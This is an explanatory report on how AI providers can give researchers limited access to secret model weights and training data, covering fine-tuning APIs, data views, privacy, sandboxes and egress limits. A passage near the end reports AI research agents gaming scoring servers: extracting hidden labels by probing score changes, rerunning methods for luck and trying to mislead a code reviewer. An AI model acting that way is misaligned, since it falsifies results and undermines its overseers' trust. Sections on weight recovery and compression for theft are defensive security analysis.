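A researcher can still use the logprobs to work out the width of a model's residual stream. Tinker lets her name several candidate tokens at one position, which Thinking Machines uses to train a model on a multiple-choice question with a loss that compares only the letters A to D. The same feature would let her collect the data from which Carlini and colleagues calculated the width, without their tricks with logit biases. For the reference model, she would need slightly more than 10,000 candidates at slightly more than 10,000 positions, or about 100 million logprobs.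 The provider has to limit the total number of logprobs, because she could get around a limit on candidates per request by repeating the same prompts with other candidates.

With a custom loss, the server runs the model forward twice instead of once. Thinking Machines says this takes 1.5 times the computation of a built-in loss and up to three times as long, and attributes the longer wait to how its servers schedule requests. The factor of 1.5 makes sense for LoRA, where the backward pass skips the gradients of the frozen weights and so takes about as much work as a forward pass. A built-in loss therefore takes about two units of work, and the extra forward pass adds a third.

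By November 2026 Tinker had a faster option, which lets a researcher register a custom loss for the server to run in a single forward and backward pass. If registering a loss means uploading code, a provider with a secret model would have to review or isolate that code, as it would a submitted hook. The slower method is still available and does not require the provider to do either.

### Many adapters on one frozen model

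A server can offer these calls to many people at once because LoRA leaves the base model alone. For a vector *x* from researcher *k*, a layer computes

$$h = W_0\,x + B_k A_k\,x$$

The large matrix *W₀* is the same for everyone, so the server can multiply many researchers' vectors by it in one batch and then add each researcher's own small correction. Tinker's default rank is 32, twice the rank in the earlier LoRA example. At that rank, the adapter for a square matrix of 100 million numbers has 640,000 numbers, or 0.64% of the matrix. If all the matrices in the reference model had this shape and each had an adapter, one researcher's adapters would take up about 13 GB. A hundred researchers would need about 1.3 TB of adapters plus one 2 TB base model, whereas a hundred fully fine-tuned models would take up 200 TB.

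Because of the same split, a training job can write only to its own adapter. It cannot damage the base model or anyone else's work, and the provider can undo all of the job's changes by no longer loading its adapter. A grant can also specify which parts of the model get an adapter (the attention blocks, the feed-forward blocks or the unembedding) and at what rank, using the training client options described in Thinking Machines' *ServiceClient*.

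This boundary depends on the server attaching the right adapter to each request and keeping each user's gradients separate. It limits where a change is stored but not how much the change affects the model's behaviour, and even a small adapter can alter that a great deal. Users can also misuse a job through the training data they supply, and screening that data is an imperfect defence.

People disagree about whether such an interface wastes computing power. Each training step needs messages over the network, and a company's own engineers could write a more specialised program for a big run. But many research runs are too small to keep a large model busy, and combining several in a batch uses the hardware better than giving each researcher a separate copy. The shared server is probably the better choice for small experiments, and the specialised program for the few largest runs, where only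 a small team needs access anyway.

### Where LoRA and the interface fall short

Thinking Machines reports in the *Tinker Documentation* that LoRA performs about as well as full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning and in supervised training on small datasets. It does significantly worse than full fine-tuning on large datasets, such as billions of tokens of further pretraining. As a very rough rule, results are good as long as the LoRA adapter has at least as many parameters as the dataset has answer tokens.

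An adapter at rank 32 on four square attention matrices in each of 61 layers has about 156 million numbers. By the rule above, it would suit up to about 156 million answer tokens. Rank 128, the highest that Tinker supported in November 2025, would raise this limit to about 625 million. A researcher who wants to teach a model a new language from 10 billion tokens of text should therefore expect poor results from such an adapter. A researcher who trains on 10,000 short answers will probably see no difference.

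Researchers can also mistake a badly chosen learning rate for a weakness of LoRA. LoRA needs a much higher learning rate than full fine-tuning, often 20 to 100 times as high, and Thinking Machines says that people who reuse their full fine-tuning rate often conclude that LoRA works badly. In safety studies that compare training methods, a poorly tuned LoRA run could make a method look harmless or useless when it is neither.

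Tinker gives a custom loss only the model's logprobs, so a researcher cannot penalise the model for activating a certain direction in the residual stream, or train it to keep its activations at layer 40 close to their old values. She also cannot add a new kind of layer, and must use one of the optimisers that the server offers.

Even methods based on outputs may need adjusting. Researchers at MIT developed a technique in which a model learns from a teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. The teacher is a moving average of the model's own past weights. Thinking Machines' example code for Tinker instead uses a fixed teacher and only its most likely tokens. Sending a full distribution for every token would mean transferring a lot of data, and none of Tinker's four calls averages weights.

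The surrogate method could also work with activations. The server would return the activation *x* of each token, the researcher's computer would calculate *d* = ∂*L*/∂*x*, and the server would backpropagate from the sum of *d·x* over all tokens. The mathematics is the same as for logprobs, but a 1,000-token sequence from the reference model would require sending 20 MB in each direction instead of 4 KB, and the researcher would receive the raw activations.

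A provider could avoid this by combining a training grant with Grant B, the earlier example in which the server returns only probe scores. The server would return one score per token, and the researcher would send back one coefficient per score. Traffic would stay as small as for logprobs. This would support losses that raise or lower a fixed probe's score, but it would not help with losses that depend on the whole activation.

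### Full fine-tuning and compatible services

In November 2025, Thinking Machines said it expected to add full fine-tuning to Tinker. A year later, Tinker's client reference still describes training runs on LoRA adapters, although it now includes a second optimiser. Other companies have adopted the same style of interface, and one already offers full fine-tuning.

Fireworks AI provides a Tinker-compatible client that can train either an adapter or all of a model's parameters. Full training requires machines reserved for that one run, which makes sense because the run changes every weight, so nobody else can share its copy. Fireworks also uses the surrogate method. Its instructions for custom losses describe the same exchange of logprobs and gradients, with the loss function running on the customer's machine.

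Baseten's Loops service has calls with the same names, including `forward_backward`, `optim_step` and `save_state`. Customers of Together AI's *Together Post-Training* also write the training loop while the company runs the hardware. A researcher can therefore move an experiment between providers with modest changes. A company with a secret model could also build an internal server that accepts code its staff already know how to write.

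Some companies may already have built such an interface for their own researchers. Thinking Machines writes in *One Year of Tinker* (2026) that it wanted to offer everyone "the same post-training API frontier labs use internally". This seems to conflict with the earlier guess that most researchers who fine-tune models at frontier developers use scripts that run on the machines holding the weights. Both could be true if those scripts call a convenient internal interface. An interface protects the weights only if its users have no other way to reach them.

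The user of such an interface may be an AI agent. In November 2026, Thinking Machines released Inkling 2 Small, a model that can fine-tune other models. In the company's own example, reported in 智东西's *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026), the model wrote an evaluation, prepared data, compared training methods and corrected its mistakes while fine-tuning a small Qwen model. This took 4 hours and 17 minutes and cost $426, and the tuned model's prediction error on new data was about 15% lower. An agent doing this work needs to start runs and read the results, but it does not need a shell on a machine that stores a frontier model.

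### Who may take the result away

Permission to train a model does not have to include permission to download the result. The provider can choose between three arrangements:

| What the researcher may take | What she can do with it on her own | What it gives away | Can the provider withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, since the adapter stays on the server | nothing | only what the calls return | yes |
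| The adapter | nothing without the base model | the shapes of the adapted matrices, some traces of activations and gradients | it can refuse to load the adapter but cannot delete copies |
| The merged model | run and retrain it without limit | all the weights | no |

Keeping the adapter on the server is enough for most experiments, because the researcher can still test the tuned model and continue training it. The provider should separately decide who may share tuned models, since a researcher could otherwise pass one to someone who was never granted access. Tinker, for example, can load checkpoints from another account with an access token and has a call for publishing a checkpoint. OpenAI's *Fine Tuning* reference lists separate commands for creating and deleting permissions on an individual checkpoint.

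Downloading an adapter is riskier than it looks. Its matrices reveal the dimensions of every layer they fit, and it also carries information from training. If *δ* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output *h*, the gradients for the two parts of the adapter are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial B} = \delta\,(A x)^{\top}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial A} = (B^{\top}\delta)\,x^{\top}$$

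Each row of the gradient for *A* is a multiple of the activation *x*. An adapter trained on millions of tokens mixes so many activations that individual ones are hard to recover. But a run on a single token could, in principle, return something close to the activation that enters each adapted matrix. Someone who compared many such runs could get values from both sides of a matrix. Adam distorts the numbers, so it is unclear how well this would work. A provider can make it much harder by requiring a minimum amount of data per exported adapter and limiting how many adapters each person may download.

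Size limits help here as well. The attention-only adapter described above takes up about 312 MB, so RAND's example of 1 GB per researcher per month would allow three downloads a month. An adapter for every matrix takes up 13 GB, far over the limit. Because the provider's own program writes the file, a thief cannot simply have it filled with encrypted weights, as they could with an unrestricted script.

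Customers who train open models on Tinker can download any checkpoint they have saved, which is not a problem because the base weights are already public. The November 2026 client can also export a checkpoint in a format that other software can load, and encrypt the files so that only chosen recipients can read them. The encryption protects a customer's model from other people, but it would not keep the weights of a closed base model from the customer, who has the key.

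A merged model contains *W₀ + BA* in place of each adapted matrix, and it runs without the provider. Its weights differ slightly from the original model's, but Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, found that someone with a small number of such models made from the same base can often recover the original weights.

A two-by-two matrix gives the idea. Suppose three merged models contain

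$$\begin{pmatrix} 5 & 1 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 4 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 0 & 7 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each adapter changed a different entry, so the most common value in each position gives the original matrix, with 2 and 1 in the first row and 0 and 3 in the second. Real adapters change nearly every entry, so taking the most common value doesn't work. But each change has a low rank, and Horwitz and colleagues used this to separate it from the shared base. Their method guesses the base and subtracts that guess from every model. It then finds the low-rank matrix closest to each difference, subtracts that matrix from the corresponding model, and averages the results to get a better guess. After enough repetitions, the guess approaches the original weights. The method worked on versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion and the language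 model Mistral.

The result matters most to a developer that publishes several tuned versions of a model but wants to keep the original private, perhaps because it lacks safety training. Someone who runs her own training jobs does not need the method, because if she can download both the merged model and the adapter, she can subtract the adapter's update to recover the base weights. She could also export a merged model before any training, while *B* is still zero, which would contain the exact base weights. A provider should therefore treat permission to download a merged model as permission to download the base weights, however little training was done.

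## Data views for a single experiment

A provider may want to protect its training data as well as its weights. The data for a commercial model can include private conversations and copyrighted books, and the mixture of sources is a trade secret.

Researchers check this data for contamination by searching it for test questions, because a model trained on the answers will score better than it should. Researchers who study memorisation measure, for example, how many copies of a passage a model has to be trained on before it repeats the passage word for word. Others want to trace a surprising behaviour back to the documents that caused it, or to choose documents for a new training run.

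Researchers without access to a model's training data have to guess what it contains from the model's behaviour. SSRC's *New Research Reveals OpenAI's Models Trained on Non-Public Copyrighted Content* (2025) describes how the AI Disclosures Project investigated whether OpenAI had trained on 34 O'Reilly books. The project used DE-COP, a method that tests whether a model can pick out the original wording of a passage from among paraphrases. A simple search of the training data would have settled the question.

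### Rows, columns and operations

A data view consists of the rows, columns and operations that one experiment requires. Rows are records, such as documents or conversations. Columns are the fields of each record, such as its text, source or date. Operations are what the researcher may do with the data, such as counting records, reading them or training a model on them.

Medical research already uses definitions like this. OpenSAFELY, a platform for research on patient records in England, used to ask for a "study definition" that listed the patients to include (rows) and the variables needed for each one (columns). For a language model's training data, four views might look like this:

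| Purpose | Rows | Columns | Operation | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination check | all documents | text | search for 1,000 test questions | one total |
| Memorisation | documents with a passage the model repeated | text | count the copies | one count per passage |
| Tracing a behaviour | documents that share wording with an answer | text, source, training stage | search and rank | a few short excerpts |
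| Choosing data | all documents from one year | source, length, quality score | filter and count | totals and document numbers |

In the last view, the researcher doesn't need to read any text. She can pass the document numbers to a training service like those described earlier, which can train on the documents for her.

### Searching the corpus

A search engine for training data has to find any phrase, however long, in trillions of tokens. *Infini-gram* (2024) does this with a suffix array, a list of every position in the text, sorted by the words that follow. Take the text "to be or not to be", with positions numbered from 0 to 5:

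| Position | Text from there on |
|---|---|
| 5 | be |
| 1 | be or not to be |
| 3 | not to be |
| 2 | or not to be |
| 4 | to be |
| 0 | to be or not to be |

All occurrences of "to be" are now next to each other, in the last two rows. The software finds the start and end of this block by repeatedly halving the list. The number of rows in the block is the number of times the phrase occurs, and the positions in those rows identify the documents that contain it. For 5 trillion tokens, about 43 halvings are enough to find one end of the block. The index takes 7 bytes per token, or 35 TB for a corpus of that size. On a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, a count took less than 20 milliseconds on average.

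*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) used this index to trace the answers of OLMo, a family of open models, to the 4.6 trillion tokens of text they were trained on. For each position in an answer, the software looks up where the rest of the answer would belong in the sorted list. The longest match is at the start of one of the two neighbouring entries, so a single lookup finds it. The software then keeps the matches made up of the rarest words and retrieves up to ten documents for each. Tracing an answer took 4.5 seconds on average in a test on 98 conversations with answers of about 458 tokens.

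In one example, OLMo solved a problem from a mathematics competition, and OLMoTrace found one step of the calculation, "10 choose 4" equals 210, word for word in the data from the last stage of training. But a match does not prove that the model learned the step from that document, and Liu and colleagues warn against treating it as a cause. *TRAK* (2023) defines the harder task of "fact tracing" as finding the training examples that cause a model to produce a fact. The classical methods for this compare gradients, which Liu and colleagues consider to require too much computation for trillions of tokens.

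Exact search also misses text that has changed slightly. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, which rarely contain a renamed variable. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 percentage points below a competing method on a measure of how highly the true source ranks. A contamination check based on exact matches can therefore miss a reworded test question.

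Even counts can reveal text the researcher has never seen. Suppose one page in the corpus contains the words "Call Anna on", followed by a ten-digit phone number. The researcher asks how often "Call Anna on 0" occurs, then "Call Anna on 1", and so on. Only one of the ten counts is above zero, which gives her the first digit. Finding the whole number takes at most 100 counts, or two seconds at 20 milliseconds each.

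Hiding all counts below ten would interfere with contamination checks, which often need to find a question that occurs only once. A safer method is to have the researcher submit her whole test in advance and return only the total number of questions found. Excerpts leak data faster than counts do. For example, OLMoTrace shows 80 tokens around a match and up to 500 on request, so a user who keeps searching for the last words of each excerpt can read through a document. This matters little for OLMo because its training data is public, although Liu and colleagues acknowledge that OLMoTrace makes personal information in that data easier to find.

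### Sending code to the data

A search index supports only searches. For anything else, the researcher can write a program and have the data's owner run it. Bennett Institute's *The Past, Present and Future of OpenSAFELY* (2025) describes how this works for patient records:

1. The researcher writes code that selects the records and analyses them. She tests it on her own computer with dummy data, which OpenSAFELY generates at random.
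2. She publishes the code on GitHub and submits it. A public website lists every job, who requested it and when.
3. OpenSAFELY runs the code on the real records inside a secure data centre.
4. She looks at the resulting tables and graphs in a viewer called Airlock, which restricts very large files and certain file types.
5. If she wants to take a result out, at least two trained people first check that it reveals nothing about any individual.

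PySyft, a free tool from the non-profit OpenMined, takes a similar approach for data of any kind. According to OpenMined's *PySyft*, the researcher develops code on mock data structured like the real data, and the owner's staff review the code before running it. In the strictest setting, an employee carries the code and results between two unconnected computers.

PySyft's best-known trial involved recommendation systems, where private data on a company's servers poses a similar problem. *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft* reports that four outside researchers studied logs of how users interacted with recommendations on LinkedIn and DailyMotion, a video site. The researchers received results without seeing the logs. When the project ended in November 2023, the software was not yet ready for use on private data without OpenMined's help.

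This arrangement suits a researcher who knows what she wants to measure. The Bennett Institute counts the dummy data as a scientific advantage because it encourages people to decide on a hypothesis first. But a language model's training data is full of things nobody expects, such as broken web pages or thousands of copies of one advertisement. Random dummy text would contain none of them, so a researcher developing a filter for bad documents has to read some real ones.

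### Random samples

A random sample lets her do that. It also lets her estimate how common something is, which she cannot do from search results alone.

The newspapers and authors suing OpenAI for copyright infringement asked for a sample of ChatGPT conversations for this kind of purpose. These are outputs, not training data, but the dispute shows how to define such a view. In *Daily News LP v. Microsoft*, an order from the US District Court for the Southern District of New York on two earlier samples required OpenAI to draw rows from its table of consumer logs by simple random sampling. The rows had to contain prompts from users believed to be in the United States, with the corresponding answers, from 14 April to 14 May 2025.

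The parties later argued over a sample of 20 million conversations. OpenAI offered to search it for conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works and hand over only those. The court insisted on the whole sample, and ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that District Judge Sidney Stein upheld that decision. He considered users' privacy sufficiently protected by the limited size of the sample, the removal of identifying details and an existing confidentiality order. The Bennett Institute is more sceptical about removing identifying details, and gives researchers no extracts of "pseudonymous" patient data because the remaining details often identify a person.

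Random sampling is a poor way to find a particular document, though it measures common things well. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) says OpenAI holds tens of billions of logs, so the sample of 20 million covers at most about 0.2% of them. If one conversation in a million reproduces a newspaper article, the sample should contain about 20 cases. If the rate is one in 100 million, there is an 82% chance that it contains none.

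The choice of rows also matters. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the court ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter against repeating protected text. Later logs would have shown how well the filter worked but revealed much less about what the model had memorised.

### Supervised inspection

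Lawyers who want to run any search across all the training data need a wider view. The *Stipulation and Order re Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2024), from the US District Court for the Southern District of New York, allowed representatives of *The New York Times* and other newspapers to inspect OpenAI's training data in a secure room. They had to give five days' notice, show identification, sign a log and leave their phones and cameras outside. They worked on a laptop connected only to the computer that held the data.

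The lawyers could run their own search programs, for several days without a break if needed. The restrictions were on what they could take out of the room. Notes could contain statistics, such as the number of matches, but no training data, and they could not be in code. To take out an excerpt, the lawyers saved it in a folder called "Print Request", and OpenAI had seven business days to release it or object.

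Anthropic and a group of authors agreed on similar terms in their *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order re Inspection Data Protocol* (2025), filed in the Northern District of California. The inspection computer would have no internet access and a short list of installed software, including Python, three data analysis packages and one language processing package. The authors' experts could request more tools with five days' notice.

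These rules allow almost any analysis, but working under them is slow and expensive. eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI Accidentally Deleted Potential Evidence in NY Times Copyright Lawsuit* (2024) reports that the newspapers' lawyers and experts spent more than 150 hours searching OpenAI's data on two virtual machines. Two weeks into the work, OpenAI's engineers accidentally erased the search results on one of them. Researchers who work on a provider's machines need an agreed backup of their results. Some courts have gone further than inspection. Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) describes an order for an AI developer to hand over a dataset under a confidential security plan.

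### How two harmless answers reveal one record

A rule that every answer must cover many people doesn't protect any one of them. Suppose a server returns counts only for groups of at least five, and a department has ten employees, one of whom was born in 1961. A researcher asks two permitted questions:

- How many of the ten employees have diabetes? The answer is 4.
- How many of the nine employees born after 1961 have diabetes? The answer is 3.

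The difference is 1, so the employee born in 1961 has diabetes. The overlapping averages of activations described earlier leak a single vector in the same way. A human checker would have to remember every previous answer to notice the problem.

Differential privacy deals with this by adding random noise to each answer. Let *M* be the procedure that produces the answers, and let *D* and *D′* be two datasets that differ in one record. *M* is ε-differentially private if, for all such pairs and every set *S* of possible outputs,

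$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S]$$

When ε is small, *M* gives almost the same results whether or not any one record is in the data. With ε = 1, someone who initially thinks a record is equally likely to be present or absent can become at most 73% sure either way after seeing the results.

One record changes a count by at most 1. To make a count private, the server can add noise *z* from a Laplace distribution, whose density is

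$$p(z) = \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,e^{-\varepsilon |z|}$$

Shifting this curve by 1 changes its height at any point by a factor of at most *e*<sup>ε</sup>, as the definition requires. The noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε.

The values of ε for successive answers add up, so a provider can set a total and deduct from it with each query. If the total for the diabetes questions is 1 and each count uses 0.5, each has noise with a standard deviation of about 2.8. The noise in their difference has a standard deviation of 4, which hides whether the true difference is 0 or 1. The table shows what happens when a total of 1 has to last for more counts:

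| Number of counts | ε for each | Standard deviation of the noise in each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 14 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 141 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 1,414 |

A common variant of the definition adds a tiny number δ to the right-hand side. The noise then only has to grow roughly with the square root of the number of queries in a long series.

The noise barely affects large totals. An error of 1,414 is irrelevant to someone who wants to know how many of three billion documents are in Spanish. It matters more in a contamination check, because differential privacy conceals whether any particular document is in the data. Adding up the results for 1,000 test questions does not solve this by itself. A single web page could list all 1,000 questions and change the total by 1,000, so the server would need 1,000 times as much noise. The server could instead count the documents that contain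 at least one of the questions. Each document changes that count by at most 1, but the noise would still hide a single leaked copy of the test.

The definition also protects each record separately, so information repeated across records gets a weaker guarantee. If a private letter appears on 500 web pages, removing one page leaves 499 copies, and the guarantee for the letter is up to 500 times weaker in ε. Providers therefore have to remove duplicates first or treat all the copies as one record.

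In the trial at LinkedIn and DailyMotion, the companies set the privacy budgets and PySyft enforced them automatically. According to the published account, this prevented leaks about individuals while giving accurate answers. The account omits the value of ε and the size of the errors, so readers cannot judge either claim.

### A trained model can carry records out

A researcher who trains a model on a data view and takes the model with her can also take much of the data, because models memorise some of their training data. OpenMined's *Duet Demo* gives the same warning about federated learning, in which several organisations train a model together and exchange weights instead of records.

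File size alone shows that two human checkers cannot review a model the way they review a table. A view of 10,000 records of 2 KB each takes up 20 MB. The attention-only adapter from the previous section takes up 312 MB, enough to store 15 copies of the view, and nobody can tell by reading the adapter's numbers whether it contains the view.

Checkers can attack the model instead. In a membership test, they compare its loss on records from the view with its loss on similar records it has never seen. If the average loss is 1.2 for the training records and 2.0 for the others, an outsider could often tell whose record the researcher used. Checkers can also enter the first half of a record and see whether the model completes it. Or they can add invented records, such as a made-up phone number, before training and test whether the model has learned them. GRAIMatter, a British project on secure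 research environments, recommended in 2022 that these environments assess trained models with simulated attacks before releasing them.

Passing these tests shows only that the attacks tried have failed. A dishonest researcher could train a model to output records after a secret password and behave normally otherwise. The provider can reduce this risk by running its own training program, as in a managed job. It can also train with differential privacy, which means limiting the length of each record's gradient and adding noise to the sum before every update. This bounds what the finished model can reveal about any one record, but usually makes the model less accurate. Often the simplest choice is to keep the model on the server and release only its test results.

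### Hidden labels and a scoring server

In some experiments, a researcher may see all of a dataset except one column. Usually that column holds the correct answers, or labels, for a test, and it stays on a scoring server. The researcher submits predictions and receives a score.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave this kind of access to AI research agents in April 2026. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a stronger model using only the often mistaken labels of a weaker one. Each agent worked in its own sandbox with the text of the training and test examples, from which Wen and colleagues had removed the correct labels. A remote server scored the agents' predictions by the share of the performance gap they recovered:

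$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{weak}}{\text{strong} - \text{weak}}$$

Here "weak" is the accuracy of the weaker model and "strong" is the accuracy the stronger model reaches when it trains on correct labels. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000.

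They also found ways to game the score. Some tried many random seeds, kept the model that happened to score best and used it to train the next one. In a separate test on code, agents ignored the weaker model and ran the programs to see which were correct.

One agent extracted the hidden labels by picking the five test examples it was least sure about, changing its prediction for one of them at a time, and checking whether the score went up or down. With 1,000 test examples and weak and strong accuracies of 60% and 80%, one changed prediction would move the PGR by 0.005, and the direction of the change would reveal the label. Rounding the score to two decimal places would hide some of these changes, but an agent could first adjust other predictions until the score is about to round up.

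Wen and colleagues found that limiting the number of submissions did little to stop the gaming. Only a very strict cap, of about ten submissions in hundreds of hours, suppressed it. Under any practical limit, the agents kept gaming the test but used their submissions more carefully. Because the agents could check their test scores so often, the 0.97 partly measures how well they adapted to that test. When Wen and colleagues applied one of the agents' best ideas to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was within the range of chance.

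A follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), gave the agents a narrower view of the data. The agents, now running on Claude Opus 4.8, had to reduce failures such as deception in small open models. They submitted a trained model instead of predictions and never saw a test example, so they could not change individual answers. A separate program ran the tests and returned overall scores, and only its user account could read the held-out data. Another copy of Opus 4.8 checked each method's code before training.

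Chen and colleagues still found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same method to try for a better score. In others, agents imitated the format of a test in their training data or tried to mislead the reviewer. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its task, and it was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked.

Hiding data does little to prevent someone from rerunning a method and keeping the best score, because this takes advantage only of the score's randomness. If results for the same method vary with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of ten runs will on average be 4.6 points above the method's mean. Chen and colleagues therefore ran a final audit with a tool called Petri and did not use its results to choose between methods.

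The count of 39 depends on a monitor that read the agents' reasoning. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* expresses cautious optimism that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to write down plans to cheat, but warns that future models may not.

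## Running researchers' code beside the weights

The interfaces described so far limit a researcher to operations that the provider has programmed or can check in advance. Some researchers and engineers need to run their own programs on a machine that holds a model. A researcher might replace the model's attention mechanism, which changes how the model computes, while an engineer might write low-level GPU programs to make it faster. Others edit the weights directly, for example by deleting half of them to see whether a smaller model still works.

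Some experiments don't need the secret model. The speed of a matrix multiplication depends mainly on the sizes of the matrices, so an engineer can often test a faster program on random matrices of the same sizes. Researchers usually test a new architecture by training small models from scratch, and those weights are worth little to a thief. The difficult cases are experiments whose results depend on the large model's actual weights. For example, researchers can't use random weights to test how deleting some of them affects a model's abilities, because a model with random weights has none.

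### From approval to deletion

Suppose a researcher wants to delete weights from the reference model in 30 different ways and measure the effect on 20 tests. The provider can run the experiment in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that it sets up for one job.

She must first request approval, listing the model version, how long she needs it, and the results she wants to take out, in this case a table of 600 scores. A second person checks whether the experiment requires the secret weights and reads her code. The review catches mistakes, but a reviewer can easily miss a few harmful lines in a long program, so the remaining steps have to work even if the code is malicious.

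The provider then copies the weights, the researcher's code and every software library she needs onto an isolated machine. If several jobs have to share one computer, a program called a hypervisor can divide it into virtual machines that each behave like a separate computer. Giving each job its own hardware costs more but removes the risk that a flaw in the hypervisor lets one job read another's memory.

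The machine has no outbound network connection to the internet or the rest of the company. A device outside the sandbox has to enforce this, because code inside could change the settings of its own machine. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets similar rules for outside partners who test its models' hacking skills. By default, their sandboxes may connect only to the API of the model under test, and the partners have to verify this before every evaluation. A sandbox that already contains the weights doesn't need even that connection.

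When the job ends, a separate program checks that the output file contains exactly 600 numbers between 0 and 100, rounds each to one decimal place and releases the table. Each number can then take 1,001 values, or about 10 bits, so the whole table can carry at most about 750 bytes of hidden information, far too little for a model. Inspection works well here because the provider knows what the file should look like. It works much less well for free-form logs, or for large arrays of numbers that could be encrypted weights.

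Finally, the provider wipes the machine. The 30 altered models are nearly complete copies of the original, so the provider has to delete them too or move them to storage with the same protection as the weights. If it filed them under "experiment results", anyone with permission to read results could take the model.

As with a cluster login, the grant is enforceable only at the boundary, which here is the edge of the sandbox. This boundary also slows research. If a program crashes after six hours, the researcher can't inspect the machine directly, and even the error message has to pass the output check.

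### How long it takes to copy a model

Many projects need to export more than 600 numbers, and most computing clusters have to send some data out to function at all. A provider can then set an egress limit, which caps how much data may leave in a given time. It makes use of the one property that distinguishes weights from most other secrets, their size. The time a thief needs to copy them is

$$T = \frac{\text{size of the weights}}{\text{compression factor} \times \text{permitted rate}}$$

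At 1 MB per second, copying the 2 TB reference model takes about 23 days. The provider has that long to notice the copying, provided that someone is looking and the thief can't shrink the file.

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) studied how much smaller the file could get in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*. Companies that compress models to run faster need a format that a server can use directly, but a thief can accept one that is useless until the model is repaired. Brown and colleagues therefore replaced groups of weights with entries from short shared lists, which saves a lot of space but damages the model. They then unpacked the model and trained it further to repair the damage.

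Brown and colleagues tested this on Qwen2-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, and measured its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing gives about 25%. The original model scored 56.5%. The repaired model scored 54.9% at 1.15 bits per weight instead of 16, and 48.4% at 0.58 bits. The repair used 1 billion tokens of text, about 0.01% of the amount used to train the original model. When they gave the same training to random weights, the result was no better than guessing, so the compressed file did contain the model's knowledge.

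Brown and colleagues call the result at 1.15 bits per weight 16-fold compression, although 16 divided by 1.15 is closer to 14. The losses were larger on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-7B, whose score fell from 70.5% to 65.5% at 3 bits and to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits. An existing compression method did equally well at 3 bits. But they repaired this model with only a twentieth as much text, so the experiment doesn't show that bigger models are harder to compress.

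They suspect the opposite. For Llama-3-70B, they report that 160-fold compression, to 0.1 bits per weight, barely changed the weights as measured by average squared error. But they did not test whether the compressed model could still answer questions. Small errors in the weights can add up over many layers, so the 160-fold figure suggests a risk but doesn't show that a model compressed that much would still work.

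The table below shows how long copying the reference model would take, based on these figures. The last column shows the daily limit at which copying would take a year.

| Version of the weights | Size | Time at 1 MB per second | Daily limit for one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed, 16 bits per weight | 2 TB | 23 days | 5.5 GB |
| 4 bits, a common format for running models | 500 GB | 5.8 days | 1.4 GB |
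| 1.15 bits, shown to work on a small model | 144 GB | 40 hours | 390 MB |
| 0.1 bits, not shown to work | 12.5 GB | 3.5 hours | 34 MB |

The third row should worry providers, because 144 GB is less than the 200 GB implied by RAND's safety margin. RAND's example of 50 researchers who each export 1 GB a month also looks weaker, because together they could take out the model in three months instead of ten. The thief would still need enough hardware to repair a trillion-parameter model, but repairing one is far cheaper than training one.

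Brown and colleagues also tested defences in the weights themselves. They fine-tuned a model to resist compression, but this made compression only 3 to 10% harder, which would stretch 40 hours to 44 at best. They also tried regularly altering the weights without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen at different times would not fit together, but an attacker could undo much of this with standard mathematics.

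Watermarks did better. Brown and colleagues hid a code in the weights that records where and when a copy was in use. The code survived ordinary fine-tuning, but they did not test it against someone deliberately trying to remove it. A watermark can help a provider find out which machine a stolen model came from, though it cannot stop the theft.

Lowering the permitted rate is a more dependable response. A research sandbox can manage with a few megabytes of outgoing data a day if the provider keeps large intermediate files on its own side. Brown and colleagues also recommend limits between a provider's own machines. For example, video requires far more outgoing data than text, so the machines that send video to users should not hold a language model's weights.

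### Anthropic's controls since 2025

Anthropic introduced egress limits with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes them as preliminary and, unlike most of the company's more than 100 new security controls, experimental. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until a thief who had already broken into its systems would find it very difficult to take the weights unnoticed. As a useful side effect, setting the limits forced the company to find out what data was leaving its systems and why.

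Two of the other measures are standard practice in security-conscious organisations. An employee who needs access to the weights has to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request, and the permission expires automatically. Company devices run only approved software, which helps protect against malware on an employee's laptop.

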